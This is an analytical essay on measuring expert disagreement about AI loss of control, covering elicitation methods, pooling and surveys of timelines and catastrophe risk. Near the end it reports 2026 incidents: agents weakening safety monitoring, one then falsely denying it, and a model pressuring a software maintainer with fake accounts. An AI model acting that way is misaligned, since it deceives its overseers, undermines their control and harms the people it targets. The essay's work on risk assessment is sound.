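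The printed disclaimer describes only a "broad consensus" and adds that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". That would be true if 38 of the 40 members supported each of the 20 most contested claims, with a different pair rejecting each one, or if 15 members rejected the passage on loss of control and supported everything else. The report contains no dissent notes, so a government cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

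If Ressa's description is accurate, the text probably omits disputed findings, as Michael Oppenheimer said the IPCC's 2007 summary did. Readers can tell from the phrase "not the ceiling" that some members are more worried than the text suggests, but not how many or about what.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written before the UN settled the panel's terms, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a procedure that would have revealed more. A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write an annual report by consensus, with a norm of including all credible positions. The experts would only have to agree that a view was credible, which is much easier than agreeing that it was right. A council of 40 governments would review the text, and any of them could add a dissent note. Amending the text or approving the report would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes.

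Dissent notes would let a government record an objection without delaying everyone else. IPCC governments have repeatedly caused such delays over their timetable. The voting rule is riskier because twenty-seven governments could overrule the experts and rewrite a finding, and fourteen could block the whole report. IPCC authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. Morse and colleagues accept some political influence because they expect governments to pay more attention to a report they have helped to approve.

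The UN instead gave the panel's members full discretion over the content. Bengio defended this separation at the launch, arguing that mixing truth with preferences distorts it, and mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. The separation protects the findings from governments, but it also makes them easier to reject, because a government that never approved the text does not have to explain why it changed its mind.

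### Whether narrower agreement avoids the contested question

A simple model helps show what governments gain from the panel's finding about control. Let *p* be the probability that AI systems become able to escape human control and try to, and *f* the probability that safeguards then fail. The probability of losing control is *p* × *f*.

Suppose experts' estimates of *p* range from 1% to 50%, and a government takes precautions against anything with a probability above 10%. If safeguards were good enough that *f* was only 1%, the product of *p* and *f* would be at most 0.5%, and the government could ignore the disagreement about *p*. If *f* were 50%, the product would range from 0.5% to 25%, and the government's decision would depend on which experts it believed.

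The finding that reliable methods of control are lacking is about *f*. The panel gave no figure, but a government that accepts the finding can no longer assume that *f* is close to zero. This is useful because the government can fund research on safeguards or require independent tests of them without waiting for experts to agree about *p*. The finding also makes the disagreement about *p* more important, but the panel's members left it out of their joint text.

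## The case for measuring the disagreement

The 40 members of the UN panel could have printed their estimates of *p* instead of leaving the subject out, and they would have had to agree only on the question. A list of 40 probabilities, with a sentence or two of reasons beside each, would have shown governments how many members were worried, how worried they were and why.

Supporters of this approach want assessors to report how many experts hold each view, or which experts do, and why. Assessors would also give probabilities where the experts can supply them. Robert Socolow proposed a simple version for the IPCC, with the wording "Some of us think" followed by a probability.

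### Ten experts and one decision

Suppose a government asks ten experts for the probability of a catastrophe. Six answer 0.1% and four answer 20%. The catastrophe would cause a loss of $50 billion, which a precaution costing $1 billion would fully prevent. The precaution is worth buying if the probability is above 2%, because the expected loss without it is then more than $1 billion.

An official who wants a single figure has to pool the ten answers, and the result depends on the method.

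| Method | Pooled probability | Expected loss without the precaution | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.05 | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 0.9% | about 0.45 | No |
| Mean | 8.06% | 4.03 | Yes |

The median, or middle answer, would still be 0.1% if the four worried experts had said 99%. Those four contribute 8 of the mean's 8.06 percentage points. The mean is the right figure for a government that thinks the six have a 60% chance of being right and the four a 40% chance.

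To find the geometric mean of the odds, the official multiplies the ten experts' odds together and takes the tenth root. The odds are 1 to 999 for each of the six and 1 to 4 for each of the four, so the result is about 0.009. Using odds avoids a contradiction that can arise when probabilities are pooled directly. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculate that the geometric mean of 1% and 99% is about 10%. The same calculation for the chance that the event does *not* happen also gives 10%, but the two should add up to 100%. Some statisticians favour geometric pooling because it gives the same answer whether experts take account of new evidence before or after their views are pooled.

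None of the ten experts believes that the probability is 8.06% or 0.9%. A government that receives only one of these figures will not know that its decision depended on which average was used. Telling it only that experts disagree would not help much more. They would also disagree if the four worried experts had said 1%, in which case no estimate would justify the precaution, or if the other six had said 3%, in which case every estimate would.

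With the full list, a minister only has to judge whether the worried group has better than about a one in ten chance of being right, which is easier than deciding who is right. The average reaches 2% when that chance is about 9.5%.

### What it is worth to find out who is right

The list also lets a government calculate the value of information, which is how much it can expect to save by learning something before it decides. If it gives the two groups a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, its best choice today is to buy the precaution, at a cost of 1. If research could show which group is right, the government would have a 60% chance of learning that it can skip the precaution, with an expected loss of 0.05, and a 40% chance of learning that it should pay 1. Its expected cost would fall to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.43, so the research is worth up to 0.57, as long as the results arrive in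 time.

Most research is less conclusive. A safety test might have a 90% chance of producing a warning sign if the worried group is right and a 10% chance if the others are. If no sign appears, the worried group's chance of being right falls from 40% to 7% and the average probability falls to 1.5%, so the government can skip the precaution. The test lowers the expected cost from 1 to about 0.85. But if the test had only an 80% chance of producing a sign when the worried group is right, the average would still be 2.7% even if no sign appeared. The government would buy the precaution whatever the result, so the test would be worthless for this decision.

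### How structured elicitation works

Experts asked by email for a probability may interpret the question differently, defer to a senior colleague or be far too confident. Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for reducing these problems. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardize it, in 1975, and found large differences between experts.

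*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies one such procedure to AI. Each expert studies the same background material, then independently gives a first estimate with written reasons. The organisers identify the questions on which the estimates differ most. The experts discuss those questions and then give second estimates, which the organisers combine. The experts do not have to reach consensus or change their answers. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, so the remaining differences are more likely to be real disagreements.

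The organisers still have to decide how much weight to give each expert. Equal weights are simple, but some experts may be much better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Roger Cooke, a specialist in applied probability, developed a method called the classical model to test this.

### Cooke's classical model

Experts first answer test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For example, in an earlier elicitation on ice sheets, experts estimated how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

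These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over 20 questions, the true answers should fall into the intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. Suppose the expert's ranges were too narrow, so the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4 instead. The organisers compare the two sets of counts by calculating 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of questions, *s* the share of answers in each interval and *p* the expected share. The result here is about 12.5. An expert whose probabilities were right would do this badly or worse only about 0.6% of the time, so the accuracy score is 0.006 out of a maximum of 1.

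Experts also receive an information score, which is higher if their ranges are narrower. For example, "between 5% and 10%" is a more useful estimate of the share of a population exposed to a hazard than "between 3% and 90%". The organisers multiply the information score by the accuracy score. Within a study, information scores usually differ by a factor of about three and accuracy scores by several orders of magnitude, so an expert cannot make up for inaccuracy by giving narrow ranges.

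The organisers give no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off. They weight each of the others in proportion to that expert's combined score, and use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions that matter. With this cut-off, experts who want as much weight as possible do best in the long run by saying what they believe.

Most experts do badly on the test questions. Colson and Cooke found that in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of about 320 experts had accuracy scores above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, lower than the overconfident expert's score in the example. In one review of six panels, experts' ratings of each other matched their years of experience and publication records but not their accuracy.

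### The ice-sheet elicitation

Michael Oppenheimer, who had criticised the IPCC for not asking experts about ice sheets in 2007, later joined Cooke and others in asking them. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reports on two-day workshops held in 2018 near Washington and London. Twenty-two experts answered 16 test questions, then estimated snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica.

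The organisers specified warming of 2°C or 5°C by 2100 so that experts who disagreed about climate sensitivity would still be answering the same question about ice. The experts discussed the questions together but answered privately. They saw provisional results on the second day and could revise their answers, though few did. Even after this preparation, the organisers had to discard answers from two people who had misinterpreted definitions or baseline values.

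Eight experts passed the accuracy cut-off of 0.01. With 5°C of warming, their weighted estimates gave a median ice-sheet contribution to sea-level rise of 51 cm by 2100, and a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. In 2013 the IPCC gave a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for a roughly comparable scenario. After adjusting for differences between the scenarios, Bamber and colleagues found that the top of their likely range was almost three times as high as the top of the IPCC's.

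They then added the expansion of seawater, other glaciers and water stored on land. The median estimate of the total rise was 111 cm, with a 17% chance of more than 174 cm and a 5% chance of more than 238 cm. The chance of a rise above 200 cm was therefore between 5% and 17%. An engineer can use these probabilities to compare the cost of a higher sea wall with the damage it might prevent.

### Objections to the numbers

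Nobody can score an expert's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI early enough for the score to be useful. Jackson and colleagues describe the same difficulty with models of AI risk, because only outcomes could validate these models, which are meant to help people avoid those outcomes. But a government that relies on the word "implausible" cannot check that judgment in time either, and it also does not know what probability the experts had in mind.

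Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial checks. Analysts can vary the inputs one at a time to see which affect the result. They can also compare how models rank safeguards by the damage each would prevent. Two models might give very different figures for expected damage but rank the safeguards in the same order, which may be all a government needs to know to choose between those safeguards.

Another worry is false precision, since the figure of 8.06% has three digits but comes from ten guesses. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts gave probabilities of catastrophic harm, which could mean outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so two experts who gave the same probability may have been thinking of very different events. Saeri and colleagues caution that their averages describe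 "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

Rounding would help, and so would printing every answer. Asking for ranges instead of single values also seems to improve forecasts. *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 test questions and found that combining the experts' full distributions and taking the median gave better predictions than combining their medians. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) adds that single-value forecasts contain such extreme errors that averaging more of them may not produce a stable answer.

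It is less clear that test questions identify the right experts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that early evidence for the classical model came from scoring the weighted combination on the same questions that had set the weights. In a 2017 paper, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the weighted combination on the rest. It beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that multiplied accuracy by information. However, it won by giving narrower ranges, and equal weights were more accurate. A government worried about surprises might reasonably prefer the wider, more accurate ranges. Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that specialists still disagree about whether to use performance weights.

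Good test questions about AI would be especially hard to write because their answers could be related. Organisers could ask for the results of capability tests due next month, but one unexpectedly strong model might push every result above the experts' ranges. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated tests with related questions and found that the standard score wrongly rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three social science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

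Someone who forecasts test results well may have no special insight into whether a future system would try to escape oversight. Colson and Cooke think elicitation is best suited to quantities that people could measure in principle, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. They warn that predictive expertise may not exist where the outcome depends heavily on behaviour. Loss of control depends on the behaviour of companies and governments as well as AI systems. Bengio's team would do better to use the classical model for measurable parts of the problem, such as the length of tasks that AI agents will complete in 2028. For the probability of loss of control, it could publish each expert's answer without performance weights.

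Finally, organisers can change the result by changing which experts they invite. If worried experts had taken the place of two of the six unworried ones in the example, the median would have risen from 0.1% to 20%. The weights given to each expert can also change the result. In a trial before the 2018 workshops, with nine experts and 3°C of warming, equal weights gave an average ice-sheet contribution of 62 cm by 2100, while performance weights, which counted only two of the experts, gave 34 cm.

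Bamber and colleagues tested for this problem. Removing any one expert barely changed the accuracy and information of the weighted combination, and the American and European panels broadly agreed. But those experts came from one field with shared methods. People who study catastrophic AI risk may have chosen the subject because they were already worried, while researchers who consider it implausible may decline an invitation to spend two days on it. Organisers could recruit separate panels of AI developers, safety researchers and forecasters, and publish each panel's answers so that readers who distrust one panel can leave it out.

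### Cheaper formats

Workshops take time, and Jackson and colleagues report that few people understand both AI and the field in which it might do harm. Some researchers are therefore experimenting with language models as simulated experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the models' ratings correlated moderately with human ratings but were biased upwards. Jackson and colleagues also see a risk of circularity in using AI systems to help estimate the danger from AI systems. For a report to governments, it would be simpler to ask the human contributors fewer questions.

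The easiest way to measure disagreement is to count how many experts hold each view. Bamber and colleagues asked 22 experts what had caused the recent acceleration in ice loss. For Greenland, 18 attributed it largely or entirely to external causes such as warming, rather than to natural variability within the ice and climate system. For West Antarctica, seven put more weight on external causes, seven attributed it largely to natural variability, and eight weighted the two equally. These counts show readers that the experts mostly agreed about Greenland but were evenly divided about West Antarctica.

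The writing team for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has more than 30 members, and they could answer an anonymous question about loss of control in a few minutes. The question would need to define loss of control, set a deadline and offer answers in bands such as "below 1%", "1% to 10%" and "above 10%". The count would describe only the contributors, not the whole field, so the report would have to say how they were chosen. Bamber and colleagues published the experts' names but labelled each expert's scores with a number instead of a name. The same approach would suit officials and company employees, because readers could check who took part without learning how each person had answered.

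Counts also make it possible to define consensus. For some questions, Saeri and colleagues used a five-point scale and reported consensus only where 90% of answers were within one point of the median. The threshold is arbitrary, but unlike the phrase "broad consensus", it has a clear meaning and lets readers compare one edition with the next.

The IPCC's guidance already suggests conditional findings. These take more work than counts, because assessors have to specify the assumptions precisely. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from about 22% to 12% when they assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" mitigation, but they may have imagined different policies from one another. Assessors also have to choose a few assumptions that matter, since three assumptions with two settings each produce eight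 questions.

Assessors could also ask each group to name in advance what would change its estimate, and by how much. An expert who puts loss of control at 0.1% might agree to raise the estimate to 5% if a deployed system evaded its developer's monitoring for a month. One who puts it at 20% might agree to lower it to 5% if monitors caught every attempt in a year of independent tests. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar use of "key risk indicators", in which experts link results on capability tests to specific numbers in a risk model. Governments could then watch for the named events between the yearly reports. The most useful indicators would be those for which the two groups expect different results, because an event that both groups expect would not help a government judge which group is right.

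## How far experts disagree about timelines and loss of control, and why

Several groups have asked experts for the kind of probabilities that Bengio's team left out, so we can check whether the team missed a consensus. Typical answers are closer together than the phrase "some experts" suggests, but the most and least worried experts still give very different probabilities.

### When experts expect human-level AI

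The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered: 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people working in industry.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Its demanding definition requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel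 would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, a condition that a newspaper could easily drop by reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050". For an expert who gave exactly these answers, the overall chance of AGI is 20% (0.8 × 0.25) by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057.

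The gap between 2039 and 2065 reflects how unsure a typical expert is, not how far apart the experts are. If researchers pool all the experts' forecasts, the variance of the pooled forecast is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their central estimates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, attributes about half of the variation to each. If each part alone had a standard deviation of 15 years, the pooled forecast's would be about 21 years. Settling every disagreement would only reduce it to 15, so a government would still have to plan for a wide range of dates.

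LEAP also shows why question wording matters. Experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030, and the average expert answered 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first announced this as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, then corrected its text. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out why the two differ. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to misjudge it, would also have answered 23%.

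An older and larger survey, run by AI Impacts in 2023, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. An assessor could have cited either date as what AI researchers believe.

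The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, which AI Impacts ran before the release of ChatGPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds a consistent shift towards earlier dates across expert surveys, but warns that framing and the choice of participants affect the answers. LEAP defines AGI differently, so its median of 2050 does not mean the shift has reversed.

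### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They answered once for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and once for a world where it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers.

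| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues seem much more alarmed. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises that study, reports that they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But in that study, a "catastrophic" outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, whereas 10% of the world's population is more than 800 million people.

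LEAP also asked about a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, much closer to the MIT figures. But definitions probably do not explain the whole difference. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks surely overlap, and the MIT figures are means, which a few very worried experts can raise.

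In the 2023 survey, half the respondents gave at least a 5% probability to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. Dietterich later served as a senior adviser to the 2026 edition of Bengio's report.

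His refusal points to a real weakness in the survey. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers and some 14% responded, so half of the respondents are only 7% of those invited. The true share could range from 7%, if none of the others shared their view, to 93%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is credible, but the survey alone cannot show where in that range the share falls.

A survey by University College London seems to point the other way. Tech Brew (2025) reports that, of more than 4,200 AI researchers, 54% said AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% said the reverse. The team explains in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it also asked "What worries you most about AI?", and only 3% prioritised existential risks. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because a researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry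 most about disinformation, which is already doing harm. The team also ran the survey in summer 2024, before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

None of these surveys measures loss of control as Bengio's team defines it. People could permanently lose control of AI without 10% of them dying, and terrorists could kill that many with an AI system that obeyed every instruction. The surveys do show that a typical expert thinks some kind of AI catastrophe is unlikely but far from impossible.

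### An attempt to make the two sides agree

Medians don't show how widely estimates vary. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from less than 0.0001% to 37%, even excluding people who answered exactly zero. The organisers then tried to find out why the estimates differed so much.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to locate the source of their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a "concerned" group, all specialists, and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

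The participants read and discussed each other's arguments, then searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether an evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The researchers calculated that the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, close the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

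The two groups can respond correctly to the same evidence and still move further apart, so their disagreement need not come from stubbornness. Suppose both see a warning sign that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each should multiply its odds by ten. The sceptics would move from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the concerned group from 20% to about 71%, which widens the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to 70. Raising the sceptics to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

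The organisers found that the groups differed mainly in their long-run expectations and in their broader view of how the world works. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, and the sceptics gave 2450. The groups were closer on the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. So most of the sceptics thought AI could do harm, but they expected it to change the world slowly enough for people to respond.

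This limits what an assessor can hope to gain from more discussion. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the journal version of the study, describes it as exploring the limits of the method. But the sample was only twenty-two people, and because one side consisted of specialists and the other mainly of generalists, the study provides less evidence about why specialists disagree with each other.

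### Why specialists disagree

Some AI experts know little about AI safety. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The experts least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

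Field thinks the gap in knowledge significantly influences how experts judge the risk. The survey cannot show this, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety. An expert might also have read the arguments, found them weak and forgotten the terms. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by giving the material to a random selection of experts and comparing their later estimates with those of the other experts. The adversarial collaboration suggests that the effect on well-informed sceptics would be small.

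Field also found that the experts fell into two groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of the first view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions are slow to adopt even very capable inventions. They also think people can keep control with familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system may access, without first solving the problem of giving AI the right goals.

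Their opponents expect AI to speed up research on AI, so that capabilities advance faster than safeguards within a few years. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control if AI takes off at full speed.

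*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) converts that figure into a cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. A probability of 10%, LEAP's median for catastrophe after rapid progress, corresponds to about 0.11. A safeguard that halved the hazard throughout would lower the 75% probability to 50% and the 10% probability to about 5%. Two forecasters with these estimates could therefore agree on how well the safeguard works and still disagree about how much to give up for it.

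Disagreement about pace accounts for only part of the disagreement about risk. An expert who accepts LEAP's medians for 2100 (10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress) and gives rapid progress a probability of *r* would estimate the overall risk at 0.10*r* + 0.02(1 − *r*), which is 3.6% if *r* is 20% and 8.4% if *r* is 80%. If one such expert were certain of rapid progress and another were certain of slow progress, their estimates would differ only fivefold. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of about 170, so they must also have disagreed about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

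The panel's written reasons support this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the threshold of 10% of the population. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to impose protections. Bengio's team could report the agreement about faster progress in its next edition. Governments could use the disagreement to decide what to examine, such as whether they could act quickly after a warning.

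Forecasters can also give similar numbers for different reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the groups' forecasts were fairly close, but the forecasters disagreed deeply about what would drive or slow progress.

It may be too early to expect a shared method. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that researchers lack clear frameworks even for thinking about what would happen if AI systems built better AI systems, which in turn built better ones. Conitzer and Narayanan were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and Kapoor was in its writing group, so the disagreement Bengio describes exists among the report's own contributors as well as outside it.

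### Is "some experts think" a fair summary?

The 2025 edition listed three groups of experts, who considered loss of control implausible, a modest risk or likely. If opinion about loss of control resembles opinion about AI catastrophes in general, the middle group is much larger than a list of three suggests. Half of the 2023 respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more, which is hard to describe as implausible. Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at only 10%, so those who consider it likely are a minority.

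The 2026 edition contrasts experts who find loss of control implausible with those who find it likely enough to merit attention. Most governments would think a 5% chance of human extinction merits attention. By that standard, at least half of the 2023 respondents belong in the second group. The share is probably higher, because some who answered 1% or 2% would also want governments to give the risk attention. Listing the two views without saying which is more common therefore probably favoured the sceptics. The edition also no longer mentions the experts who consider loss of control likely, so governments reading it won't learn that people such as Irving exist.

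Bengio and colleagues had access to the 2023 survey, but LEAP's catastrophe forecasts came out four months after they published. They could have written that most surveyed AI researchers considered an outcome as bad as extinction unlikely but not negligible, and that estimates ranged from almost zero to more than 50%. They would have needed to add that most invited researchers did not respond.

That sentence would describe opinion, not scientific consensus. Bommasani defines consensus as general agreement based on rigorous evidence that accumulates over time. If nine in ten experts gave loss of control a 5% chance, they would agree, but without past cases or an accepted method to support the number. Assessors should not present such agreement as comparable to the IPCC's agreement about the cause of global warming.

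The result also depends on who counts as an expert. Computer scientists made up less than a quarter of LEAP's experts in its second wave. That is a drawback when the question is whether a model could evade monitoring, but economists may know more about how quickly companies will give AI systems important work. Field's results suggest that people who publish on machine learning do not necessarily know the arguments about control. But counting only safety researchers would favour people who were already worried. LEAP reports the forecasts of experts and superforecasters separately, so readers can compare them.

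Officials have expertise too, but surveys of them can be hard to interpret. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect systems resembling AGI within a few years. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone with an estimate of 2% and a threshold of 1% counts the same as someone with an estimate of 50% and a threshold of 30%.

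Some critics object to the whole subject. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. This argument concerns priorities and motives, so an assessor should not count it as an estimate that loss of control is implausible.

### What 2026 did to the forecasts

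In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. On 8 May METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is about six times as long, or 2.6 doublings. At the rate cited by the UN panel, one doubling every four to seven months, this increase should have taken 10 to 18 months. It was faster than the trend even after allowing for the fact that the half-hour figure described models that were already a few months old.

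The median forecast from LEAP's experts was that by the end of 2026 a model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with an 80% success rate, and the Mythos preview nearly reached that in May. The experts expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks at that rate by 2030, while superforecasters expected it by 2028. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their success rate on those tasks may be below 80%, but the experts' forecast of 2030 now looks too late.

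The panel was also widely split in 2025 on when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. This happened in November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, with an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But forecasters do not always underestimate the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Half of those forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy over one year is a reason to take their short-term forecasts seriously, but it is little evidence that their views on catastrophe are right.

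The report's 20% and 8% forecasts of a tripling in the pace of progress have not reached their deadline, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives as 2029. The paper also collects newer evidence. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the Mythos preview made them about four times as productive, which the paper considers a likely overstatement. In a comparison of research decisions, the model's choices beat those of human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance in May that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark has a financial interest in the answer, and a system might be able to do this without tripling the pace of progress. Even so, forecasts made in August 2025 are now a poor guide to what experts believe.

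The incidents of 2026 also weaken one reassurance in the 2025 edition, that models' attempts to undermine oversight usually failed in basic ways or were easy to detect. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm, and people were able to stop the agents. These cases do not meet the 2026 edition's definition of loss of control, but agents can now do outside the laboratory some of what the 2025 edition described only in tests.

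METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is the closest thing to an independent check of the claim that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. So the agreed finding of February probably still held in July, but it depended largely on the models' limited capabilities, which had been growing all year.

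### Have expert views converged?

More insiders are now saying publicly that they are worried. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that in late September AI pioneers and executives warned that the world was not ready for an "intelligence explosion". *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin) attributes the alarm to both the incidents and such warnings.

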